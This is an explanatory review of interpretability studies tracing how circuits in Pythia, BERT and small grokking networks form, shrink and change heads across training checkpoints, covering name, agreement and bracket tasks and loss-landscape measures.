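Tigges and colleagues provide the main evidence that a circuit's algorithm can carry over from one checkpoint to another. They studied four tasks in Pythia: choosing the right name, choosing *he* or *she* to match a name, completing a year so that a war ends after it starts, and making a verb agree with its subject ("The keys on the cabinet" needs *are*). They measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they also searched for a circuit at each checkpoint, using the fast patching approximation and the 80% performance threshold described earlier.

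The attention heads that matter for this task appeared after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. Name-movers formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models got better at choosing names. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned to choose names fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter one.

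Once a model had learned a task, its performance rarely declined, but the heads responsible changed. In Pythia 160M, L4H6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The year task relies partly on successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as *Friday* after *Thursday*. The model's main successor head, L5H9, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as L11H0 was gaining it.

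To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the name circuit at the final checkpoint. They found the same three steps as in GPT-2, although the 160M model spots the repeated name without duplicate-token heads. They then devised a score for each link in the chain, which gives the share of the effect at that link that comes from the expected kinds of head:

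- **Output:** the share of all heads' direct effect on the logit difference that comes from name-mover and copy-suppression heads.
- **Steering:** the share of earlier heads' effect on the name-movers that comes from S-inhibition heads.
- **Detection:** the share of earlier heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

Suppose the effects of all earlier heads on the name-movers add up to 2 units of logit difference, and the S-inhibition heads account for 1.2 of them. The steering score is then 60%. If the model switched to another way of steering the name-movers, this score would fall.

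Tigges and colleagues computed the scores at every checkpoint of Pythia 160M after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints of larger models up to 2.8 billion parameters. The output score stayed above 70%, the others were generally above 50%, and none changed sharply when heads entered or left the circuit. The team reclassified the heads by function at each checkpoint, so the scores test the algorithm and can stay high even when the heads that carry it out change.

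### What the scores leave open

With a steering score of 60%, the other 40% of the effect comes from heads that fit no known category, and those heads could start to work differently without changing the score much. The detection score is the weakest of the three, because a head only has to score above average for induction or duplicate-token behaviour to be classified as that type. Tigges and colleagues also inspected these heads' attention patterns by hand, which makes misclassification less likely, but the classification is still looser than for name-movers.

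The scores also depend on the final circuit, because they measure how closely an earlier checkpoint's algorithm resembles the finished model's. Tigges and colleagues applied them only after every type of component had appeared in the circuit, so the scores provide no evidence about what the model did before then.

Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm for only one of their four tasks. More evidence would have helped with the pronoun circuit, because its components sometimes changed considerably even late in training. The circuit could be using new heads for the old steps, as the name circuit does, or it could be using new steps. Overlap between lists of components can't distinguish these possibilities.

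For all four tasks, overlap with the final circuit rose as training went on, but components still joined and left the circuit at every checkpoint. Circuits changed less in larger models than in those with 70 or 160 million parameters. The clearest examples of turnover come from Pythia 160M, so they may show more change than a larger model's circuit would.

All the models come from one family and were trained on the same text, and even small models can do the tasks. Tigges and colleagues think it quite possible that harder tasks, which can be solved in more than one way, would show different trends.

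### Why losing a head may cost so little

Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair helps keep performance steady while heads change. Self-repair is the tendency of later parts of a network to compensate when an earlier part stops working. Wang and colleagues observed it when they removed all three name-movers from GPT-2 and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the right name. Wang and colleagues call the eight strongest of these heads "backup name-movers". Half of the eight closely resembled ordinary name-movers even before the removal.

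McDougall and colleagues identified two mechanisms behind this repair. Copy-suppression heads push down names that earlier heads have promoted, so when the name-movers stop promoting *Mary*, these heads stop pushing it down. This accounts for 39% of the repair in GPT-2. Backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name-movers are copying, and attend to it more when the name-movers are removed.

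Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors networks with backup components. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents similar compensation between layers in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports compensation for individual heads in Pythia 1B, on ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers had backups, but these compensated only partially, and removing such a head still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits.

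Self-repair takes place within a single run of the network and turnover over thousands of weight updates, but self-repair could lead to turnover. If backup heads immediately compensate for most of L4H6's lost contribution when it starts to fade, the model's predictions would hardly get worse, so training would do little to restore the head. Tigges and colleagues leave the mechanism behind turnover to future work. One test would be to remove L4H6 shortly before 30 billion tokens and see whether the heads that compensate are the ones that later take over its role.

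Self-repair also makes a list of important heads less useful for controlling a model. Switching off GPT-2's three name-movers would not stop it from choosing the right name, even if those heads were identified at the final checkpoint.

### Early in training, the models prefer the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the period the three scores leave out. They measured how often Pythia models gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one. Before training, this accuracy is near 0.5, the level expected from guessing. It then falls well below 0.5, reaching a low of 0.317 in Pythia 160M, before rising to nearly 1.

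The model's overall performance doesn't reveal this problem. On a fixed sample of its training corpus, the 160M model's loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000, where accuracy on names is lowest, and to 2.96 at step 3,000. The problem would not be obvious from text the model writes either. At step 2,000, its top prediction is neither name in almost 99% of the prompts. It gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, so the preference appears only when someone compares the two names directly.

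The dip also doesn't depend on the particular sentences or training run. Dahiya and Blondin found it with new names and sentence templates, with two-token names, and in all nine retrained versions of the 160M model they tested. On 34 sentences they wrote by hand with more varied wording, the 160M model chose the right name only 3% of the time.

To locate the cause, they patched the residual stream at the second *John* in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model, using values from a sentence with a different name in that position. At step 2,000, this raised the average logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200. At the final checkpoint, the same intervention lowered it from +3.790 to −0.333. So the information at the second *John* pushes the model toward the wrong name early in training, but the model later depends on it to choose the right one.

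Replacing the same values with random numbers of equal overall size changed the logit difference by +0.920 at the early checkpoint and −4.126 at the late one. The effect therefore comes from destroying what was at that position, not from bringing in another name. Dahiya and Blondin also tried random replacement at the first *John*, at *Mary* and at the word after the first *John*. Some effects were large, but none changed sign between the two checkpoints.

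### Copying develops before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin then looked for heads that push the early model towards the wrong name. In Pythia 160M they selected 21 of the 144 heads and replaced each one's output at the last word with its average output on sentences in which no name repeats. This raised the logit difference by 0.804 on sentences with different names and templates from those used to select the heads. The same procedure raised it by 0.285 in Pythia 410M and 0.381 in Pythia 1B.

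To test whether these heads copy names, the researchers changed only what the heads read at the first *John*, substituting a different name. In the 160M model, the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.26 and that of the original name fell by 2.03, as expected if the heads copy the name they read.

The result is more specific to these heads in some models than in others. In the official 160M model, 200 other sets of heads with similar attention and output had almost no effect. Dahiya and Blondin also used a second 160M model with more closely spaced checkpoints, where the best comparison set did nearly as well as the selected one. On a stricter measure, which also required the right name to gain on an unrelated third name, the effect was clearly positive only in the official 160M and 410M models.

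The finished model has something to counter this copying. Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head of the final 160M model with its average output, and found that L8H9 contributed most to the preference for the right name. This head attends from the last word to the second *John* and lowers John's logit, much like the copy-suppression heads that Tigges and colleagues describe. They then followed L8H9 back through training:

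| Step | Tokens | Share of attention on the second *John* | Output towards *John* (negative lowers its logit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 4.2 billion | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (final) | 300 billion | 0.934 | −6.220 |

Between steps 2,000 and 3,000 (0.7% of the training run), head L8H9 goes from giving the second *John* almost no attention to giving it most of its attention. A researcher who studied the circuit at step 2,000 would have had no reason to include this head.

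Attention patterns alone don't establish that this change caused the recovery, so Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the same head of the early checkpoint. The rest of the early model stayed as it was and computed its own activations. They repeated this with the corresponding head in two larger models:

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Logit difference there | With the mature head | Final logit difference | Share of total improvement recovered |
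|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.317 at step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.293 at step 2,000 | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 68% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.363 at step 1,000 | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 41% |

Transplanting one mature head into the early network is enough to reverse the average preference in each model, while transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together recovered at most 11%. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 still left the 160M and 410M models below chance, so the early head isn't just a weaker version of the mature one. The transplant can work only if the rest of the early network already supplies inputs that the mature head can use, so at step 2,000 the model mainly lacked a component rather than the information.

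But the suppressing head is only part of the circuit. In Pythia 410M, adding the mature weights of the eight heads that most strongly promote the right name raised recovery from 68% to 88%. When Dahiya and Blondin disabled the suppressing head in the finished models, the logit difference fell by 1.6 to 2.7, but accuracy was still between 0.78 and 0.99.

### How the two findings fit together

Tigges and colleagues began scoring the algorithm once the circuit had all its parts. Dahiya and Blondin describe the period before that, when the heads that copy names are active but the head that will suppress the repeated name is not. Both results can be true of the same model, and in Pythia 160M they involve some of the same heads. The 21 harmful heads at step 2,000 include L4H6, which Tigges and colleagues classify as a name-mover from about the same point in training, and L5H9, the main successor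 head in their study.

A name-mover copies whichever name it attends to. Until other parts of the circuit steer its attention away from *John* or suppress *John* afterwards, copying can favour the wrong answer. Once those parts are in place, the same copying helps. This would explain why the 21 heads, measured as a group, later switched from hurting the 160M model to helping it. Dahiya and Blondin didn't report this switch for L4H6 separately, so the claim that L4H6 itself switched is an inference from the two studies.

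Someone studying an early checkpoint could have found that L4H6 copies names and that it makes the model choose the wrong name. The first finding would have stayed true for about another 26 billion tokens, but the second might have stopped being true within a few thousand steps. A description of what a head does can still hold after the head's effect on the answer reverses, because that effect depends on the other heads.

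Tigges and colleagues suggest that analysing a circuit at one point in training can give insight into both earlier and later phases. For the name circuit, the evidence supports this only back to the time the circuit formed. Before that, the standard procedure for finding a circuit fails, because the circuit has to preserve the model's performance, and at step 2,000 the model prefers the wrong name.

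### How general the early stage is

Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in other models, though they established the full account of copying and suppression only for the 160M, 410M and 1B models. Patching the second mention helped early and hurt late in Pythia 6.9B and 12B and in OLMo 1B, although the early benefit in OLMo was only 0.045. In two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained separately, information about repetition was again harmful before the suppressing head became active. That head was L10H10 in one model and L10H7 in the other, so the order of events was more consistent than the head's location.

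It is still unclear why copying develops before suppression. McDougall and colleagues offered three speculative theories, one of which was that suppression heads form to restrain earlier, indiscriminate copying, and they suggested using checkpoints to test it. The order that Dahiya and Blondin observed fits this theory, but doesn't show that copying causes suppression to develop. Showing this would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

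Their small training runs show that the early dip in accuracy depends on the training data. They trained eight-layer models on Wikipedia text and replaced some of it with sentences like the one about John and Mary. When they replaced 5% or 15% of the text, accuracy on unfamiliar names dipped below 0.5 and later reached about 0.9. When they replaced 30%, accuracy didn't dip, and in the main run it ended lower, at 0.76. A copy trained briefly on a different mixture of text could therefore skip the misleading stage that the full model goes through.

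A copy could also get stuck in that stage. Dahiya and Blondin trained two more eight-layer models on ordinary web text alone, for 105,000 and 200,000 steps. Both came to prefer the repeated name on average, and neither developed Pythia's strong preference for the right name. Their final logit differences were −0.23 and +0.14, compared with +3.79 for Pythia 160M. Anyone who studied such a model in place of Pythia would find the harmful early mechanism and could mistake it for the final one.

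Measuring accuracy on the task before looking for a circuit takes little effort and would catch most of these cases, but not all. In the year task, Pythia 410M was already slightly above chance at step 1,000 (accuracy 0.553), yet replacing its internal representation of the starting year with that of a different year improved its score by 0.097. At the final checkpoint, the same replacement lowered the score by 0.667. The effect did not reverse in subject-verb agreement, where patching the distracting noun between subject and verb had a small positive effect throughout training.

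## Grammar and brackets: circuits that shrink and move after the skill is learned

Tigges and colleagues included subject-verb agreement among the four tasks they studied in Pythia, but treated each MLP block as a single component. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced the agreement circuit down to individual neurons in Pythia 1B and in ten runs of Pythia 410M with different seeds, nine of them from the PolyPythias collection. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but the circuit behind it kept changing long afterwards.

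### Measuring how much a circuit controls

The test sentences come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". For each sentence, Yao and colleagues divided the probability of the verb that fits the first sentence by the probability of the verb that fits the second, then took the logarithm. They call the average the agreement gap. In the finished Pythia 1B, it is +3.48 for the first sentences in the pairs and −3.48 for the second, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

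They measured how necessary a group of components was by replacing its activations with average values and recording what share of the gap disappeared. If the gap falls from 3.48 to 0.76, the group is 78% necessary. They measured sufficiency by giving the group its activations from the other sentence of the pair and recording how far the gap moved towards that sentence's gap. If the other sentence's gap is −3.48, a fall from 3.48 to −2.29 covers 5.77 of the 6.96 units between them, so the group is 83% sufficient.

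Yao and colleagues then ranked all the MLP neurons at the subject's position by their estimated support for the right verb, calculated as each neuron's activation times the gradient of the gap with respect to that activation. Their main measure of circuit size, *k*50, is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that are together at least 50% necessary and at least 50% sufficient. The counts are approximate because they tested groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and interpolated between them.

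### Accuracy settles while the circuit shrinks

Through step 512, every model favoured singular verbs whatever the subject. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both verbs right, so accuracy was below 2%. Median accuracy across the ten 410M runs was 96.9% by step 2,000, or 4.2 billion tokens, and 91.7% at the end of training. Pythia 1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% over the same period. Its late errors involve a distracting noun of the opposite number, but its average agreement gap grew slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48. A finding about behaviour at step 2,000 therefore holds well for the fully trained model.

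The number of neurons behind that behaviour fell sharply over the same period. This table gives *k*50 for Pythia 1B, the median of eight 410M runs, and the two 410M runs in which the training loss suddenly spiked:

| Step | Pythia 1B | 410M, median of eight runs | 410M, seed 3 (loss spike) | 410M, seed 4 (loss spike) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 473 | 491 | 446 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 154 | 68 | 357 |
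| 8,000 | 42 | 51 | 35 | 349 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 20 | 14 | 160 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 16 | 12 | 35 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 14 | 30 | 255 |

Most of the shrinking was over by step 18,000, an eighth of the way through training. After that the trend is less clear. The count for Pythia 1B doubled and then partly fell back, and in two of the eight ordinary 410M runs it more than doubled from its lowest point. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the count for Pythia 1B also rose at the final checkpoint. Yao and colleagues suggest that neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb were contributing more by then, and a count at the subject's position leaves those neurons out.

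A poor ranking of neurons at early checkpoints could also produce a large early count by placing useful neurons far down the list, but another comparison in Pythia 1B makes this less likely. Yao and colleagues measured how much 1,024 neurons added to the effect of the attention heads alone, and the top 16's share of that gain. At step 2,000, the top 16 provided 12% of the gain in necessity and 18% of the gain in sufficiency. At the final checkpoint, they provided 52% and 65%. A second scoring method gave nearly the same figures.

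Yao and colleagues compare this history to grokking, in which a model that has memorized its training examples later switches to a general rule. The resemblance is only partial, because in grokking the switch improves performance on new examples, whereas these models could already handle agreement before their circuits shrank.

### The late neurons were mostly there early

The smaller circuits consist mostly of neurons from the larger ones. Pythia 1B's circuit had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 of them were still in the final circuit of 31. In the 410M runs, a median of 85% of the neurons in a run's smallest circuit were in the circuit at every checkpoint after step 8,000.

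Pythia 1B's very large circuit at step 2,000, with 555 neurons, already contained 70 of the 83 neurons in its circuit at step 5,000, a recall of 0.84. A random set of 555 of the model's 131,072 MLP neurons would be expected to contain less than one of those 83. The Jaccard overlap between the two circuits is only 0.12, because the other 485 neurons in the early circuit had dropped out by step 5,000.

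An early list of neurons is therefore more useful here than an early list of induction heads, which missed heads that later became important. The neuron list's main fault is its length. Someone who monitored all 42 neurons from step 8,000 would still be watching at least 18 of the final 31.

### The route from subject to verb moves

Once neurons at the subject have registered its number, an attention head has to carry that information to the last word, where the model predicts the verb. In Pythia 1B, different heads did this at different times. The table gives each head's necessity or sufficiency, whichever is lower:

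| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

A researcher who studied the model at step 2,000 would have picked L15H7 as the main head and had no reason to look at L13H7. Switching off L15H7 in the finished model would hardly affect agreement.

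As the heads changed during training, so did the heads that the neurons worked through. To see which head a neuron worked through, Yao and colleagues altered the neuron, then repeated the test while blocking the change from passing through a given head. Early in training, most of the top-ranked neurons worked through L15H7. Later, many worked through both L15H7 and L13H7, and by the end most worked through L13H7. This shift can happen without any change in the neuron itself, because any head in a later layer can read the neuron's output from the residual stream.

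The algorithm stayed the same in outline but changed in detail. Both early and late in training, the models encoded the subject's number, carried it to the last word and chose a verb. The two layer-15 heads read the number almost entirely from the subject itself, but L13H7 increasingly read some of it from the preposition, such as *near*, an intermediate step that was absent at step 2,000. In the finished model, swapping only what L13H7 reads from the subject has a sufficiency of 38%, and swapping only what it reads from the preposition has a sufficiency of 18%.

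The three most important heads at step 2,000 were not the same as those at the end of training in any of the 11 models. This overstates the change, because the third-ranked head can have very little importance. In Pythia 1B, it scored only about 7% at both checkpoints. The top-ranked head stayed the same in four of the ten 410M runs. In the other six, the new top head was in an earlier layer three times, a later layer twice, and the same layer once.

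The leading head's early score may help predict whether it stays in the lead. Excluding the two runs with loss spikes, five models had a leading head that scored above 65% at step 2,000, and four of those heads still led at the end. In the other four models, the leading head scored below 60% and was later replaced. Nine models are too few to establish a rule, and one head with an early score of 85% was replaced.

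### What a loss spike does to the circuit

In the two 410M runs with loss spikes, the circuit changed much more abruptly. In seed 3, *k*50 jumped at step 83,000, when the loss spiked, and then fell again. The model kept its ability to make verbs agree, but none of the 12 neurons in its circuit at step 50,000 was among the final 30. In seed 4, the loss spiked at step 123,000, and the model lost much of the skill and had to relearn it. Its final circuit of 255 neurons included only one of the 35 from step 50,000. Yao and colleagues think that training ended before this circuit had time to shrink.

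When Yao and colleagues compared these two checkpoints in every other model, at least nine-tenths of the smaller circuit's neurons were also in the larger one. A loss spike between the studied checkpoint and the finished model is therefore a good reason to repeat the analysis, and developers can see such spikes in the training log. A grammar test would not have revealed the change, because seed 3 passed it with an entirely different set of neurons.

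### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues built a much smaller circuit by hand for the fully trained Pythia 1B. It consists of ten neurons at the subject's position, attention head L13H7, and eight neurons at the last word. The subject neurons are active on plural nouns and nearly inactive on singular nouns and non-nouns. Of the eight neurons at the last word, three promote the correct verb and five oppose it. Removing those five together widens the agreement gap by about 25%.

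This circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Including every MLP neuron in the relevant layers and positions, which is about 6,000 times as many neurons, raises these figures only to 83% and 88%. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounts for nearly all of its effect on agreement.

The circuit also works on sentences that Yao and colleagues did not use to find it. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, and it still worked with new subjects, new verbs and relative clauses. Sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The eight neurons at the last word may therefore be specific to predictions that directly follow a noun.

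Selecting the circuit required several judgment calls, and it leaves out parts that matter, such as L15H2 and the neurons at the preposition. It also leaves out the first layer's MLP, whose removal damages the model's predictions generally. So the circuit describes the main path in one finished model. A similarly small circuit would have captured little at step 2,000, when the top 16 neurons provided less than a fifth of the gain from the top 1,024.

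### Does the model need the early structure?

Yao and colleagues suggest that the large early circuit serves as a scaffold for the smaller one, but they did not test this. Testing it would require changing the early structure during training and seeing what develops later. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had already done something similar in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, an older kind of transformer that learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides.

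Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues took the best head for each relation and measured how often its strongest attention link pointed to the right word. In all three of their training runs, this score rose sharply within a brief window, while the loss was dropping steeply. Soon afterwards, the model began to do better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model rates grammatical sentences as more likely than ungrammatical ones.

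They then added a penalty to the training loss that discouraged attention between grammatically linked words. They applied it either throughout training or only for the first 3,000 steps:

| Training | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
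| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

When the penalty lasted throughout training, the model never caught up in grammar. Ending the penalty at step 3,000 did no harm, and the attention pattern then appeared sooner than in normal training. If the penalty lasted much longer, the attention score never rose sharply. By about step 6,000, the penalized model had started to develop a different strategy, which seems to rely on more distant context. The model did worst when the penalty ended during that transition.

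At step 100,000, the brief penalty seemed to have improved the model slightly, with a small but statistically significant difference in loss. That advantage had disappeared by step 300,000, so a study that stopped at the earlier checkpoint would have reported a benefit that didn't last. Chen and colleagues left out later checkpoints because training became unstable, so even their step 300,000 results come from less than a third of the way through the planned million steps.

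Chen and colleagues' results suggest that BERT needs grammatical attention to learn grammar well. This is hard to establish from finished models, since across 25 finished BERT models with different seeds, the strength of the attention pattern did not correlate with the BLiMP score. But the experiment is only indirect evidence for a scaffold in Pythia. The penalty acted on every head and every grammatical relation at once, and they accept that it may have suppressed something closely related to the pattern they measured. They also didn't test whether the heads that form first determine which heads carry out the task later.

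### Matching brackets with fewer components

The same shrinking and reassignment appear in a task that doesn't involve ordinary grammar. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1B on strings of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to keep track of which brackets are still open. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is ")".

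Pythia 1B learned this only partly. With four types of bracket, the fully trained model's top prediction was the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point too. When Ji and colleagues considered only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

They estimated the circuit's size by removing the model's components and restoring them one at a time until the model recovered 80% of its normal logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one. With two types of bracket, this took 24 of the 144 heads and MLP blocks at step 1,000, 22 at step 4,000, 16 at step 16,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at the end. This kind of search doesn't always find the smallest possible circuit, so a difference of one component means little, but the fall from 24 to 13 is less likely to be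 an artifact of the search.

Some heads went from helping to hurting. Removing L7H4 lowered the logit difference by 0.28 at step 1,000 but raised it by 0.24 at step 32,000. In between, the head was harmful at step 3,000 and helpful again at step 5,000. L7H5 contributed 0.24 at step 3,000, but by step 32,000 the model did slightly better without it. By the end of training, removing either head changed the difference by about 0.05 or less, while L7H2, in the same layer, still contributed 0.22.

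The eight heads in the first layer compensated for one another at step 32,000, but less so at the final checkpoint. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the logit difference by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. At the final checkpoint, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33. The intact model's logit difference was almost identical at the two checkpoints (3.55 and 3.54). Someone who only removed heads one at a time at step 32,000 would have concluded that the first layer's heads hardly mattered, which was false at both checkpoints.

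### Can the geometry of the loss reveal a change?

Removing components one by one for every task and checkpoint is a lot of work, so some researchers hope to detect changes in a mechanism from the loss landscape, or how the loss changes with the weights. Their main tool is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near their trained values.

Near a model's trained weights, the volume of weight settings that keep the loss within ε of its trained value is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises as *u*² when one weight moves by *u*, the allowed range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so that weight adds 1/2 to λ. If the loss rises as *u*⁴, the range is proportional to ε^(1/4), and the weight adds 1/4. A weight that can move without changing the loss adds nothing. If the loss depends only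 on the sum of two weights' movements, as in (*u* + *v*)², one weight can rise while the other falls, so together they add 1/2 rather than 1.

A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights barely affect the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that estimates of the coefficient shift at the same points in training as known changes in a transformer's structure. They add that this evidence is largely retrospective, because researchers matched the shifts to events they already knew about. Nobody had yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

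Ji and colleagues tested whether such measurements agree with ablation. The usual way to estimate the coefficient is to sample weight settings near the trained ones and average the increase in loss. In Pythia 1B, they found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. They limited their own samples to settings that left the predictions nearly unchanged. The loss there is almost exactly quadratic, so they mostly measured its curvature. They summarized each component's curvature with the Fisher trace, which adds up how steeply the predictions change in every direction the component's weights can move.

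They then tested whether a component's Fisher trace changed when the effect of removing the component changed. The median correlation between these changes from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is a partial rank correlation, which compares how the changes rank after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

Most of that agreement reflects a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation results with the median results for all 144 components, the correlation was still 0.50. When they used the results of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. A change in one component's Fisher trace therefore suggests that the model is reorganizing but is weak evidence of which component is involved. This is partly because the trace depends on the rest of the network. In a sample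 of 33 components, a component's own weights accounted for only about a fifth of the changes in its trace, and the layers before and after it accounted for the rest.

Two other measures were more specific. The first measures how much the predictions change when a component's output becomes slightly stronger or weaker. Changes in this measure had a 0.97 correlation with changes in the ablation effect, as expected, because weakening a component's output is a mild form of ablation. The second roughly counts the directions in which the loss rises steeply. Its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the ablation effect across all components, but only 0.09 across the 26 in the bracket circuit, which a researcher would most want to follow. Ji and colleagues explain that these 26 components gained influence mainly along directions that the loss already constrained, so the count stayed almost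 the same.

The Fisher trace also failed to capture the joint effect of the first layer's heads. The sum of their traces correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03). Agreement with ablation may not extend beyond artificial strings either. In the finished model, estimates of the local learning coefficient ranked components much as ablation did on the bracket strings (a correlation of 0.64), but much less so on brackets in natural text (0.16). A researcher still has to ablate a component at both checkpoints to find out whether it has kept its role, preferably together with the components that might compensate for its loss.

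## Toy tasks in which one solution replaces another

In the language-model circuits described so far, heads and neurons joined and left during training while the main steps of the algorithm stayed much the same. Small networks trained on a single artificial task sometimes replace the algorithm itself. In one closely studied case, a network learning modular addition first memorizes answers and later calculates them. In another, a network learning to label handwritten characters first reads the label from its prompt and later relies partly on memory. In both cases, an accurate account of an early checkpoint would describe a method that the final network has largely dropped.

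### How a small network learns to add

In modular addition, sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 30 equals 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. Each of the 40,000 training steps used every sum in the training set.

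A network learning to do sums soon answered all the training sums correctly but did badly on the test sums. Its test accuracy stayed low for thousands of steps before rising to nearly 100% at around step 10,000. Researchers use the term grokking for this pattern, in which a network fits its training examples but starts to generalize only after much more training.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places the numbers around several circles and adds their angles:

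1. On circle *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The network represents *a* by the sine and cosine of this angle, and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle. For the cosine, the identity is cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and add up the results from all the circles. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

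The network used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. On the first circle, 100 is at 140.2° and 30 is at 258.1°. These angles add up to a full turn plus 38.2°, which is the angle of 17, so 17 scores 1. But 25 is only about 3° away and scores 0.998, so one circle barely separates the two answers. If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

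Several tests supported this description. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, and keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%.

### The circuit forms before test accuracy rises

Knowing the final algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, so it falls as the calculating circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when they removed the key frequencies and kept everything else. It rises when the network stops relying on memorized answers. The two measures divide training into three phases:

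| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Neither training loss nor test loss reflected the change inside the network during the 8,000 steps of circuit formation. Test accuracy improved only in the cleanup phase, when the network lost what it had memorized. Poor performance therefore doesn't show that the final mechanism is absent. The order was reversed for grammar in Pythia, where accuracy stabilized before the circuit shrank.

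Restricted and excluded loss are seriously limited as early warnings because calculating them requires the key frequencies of the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the network's weights were in a few frequencies, which can be done without knowing what those frequencies are. But that measure rose sharply only during cleanup, and they had no way to predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

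### Why calculation replaces memory

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training minimizes the prediction loss plus α/2 times the square of the parameter norm (the length of the weight vector). Once the network gets every training answer right, making the logits for the right answers larger still reduces the prediction loss, but this usually takes larger weights, which increases the penalty.

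A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm. Suppose the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 20 to give the right answer a logit of 10, and the calculating circuit needs a norm of 10. Their penalties are then 200α and 50α. Training can lower the total by strengthening the calculating circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

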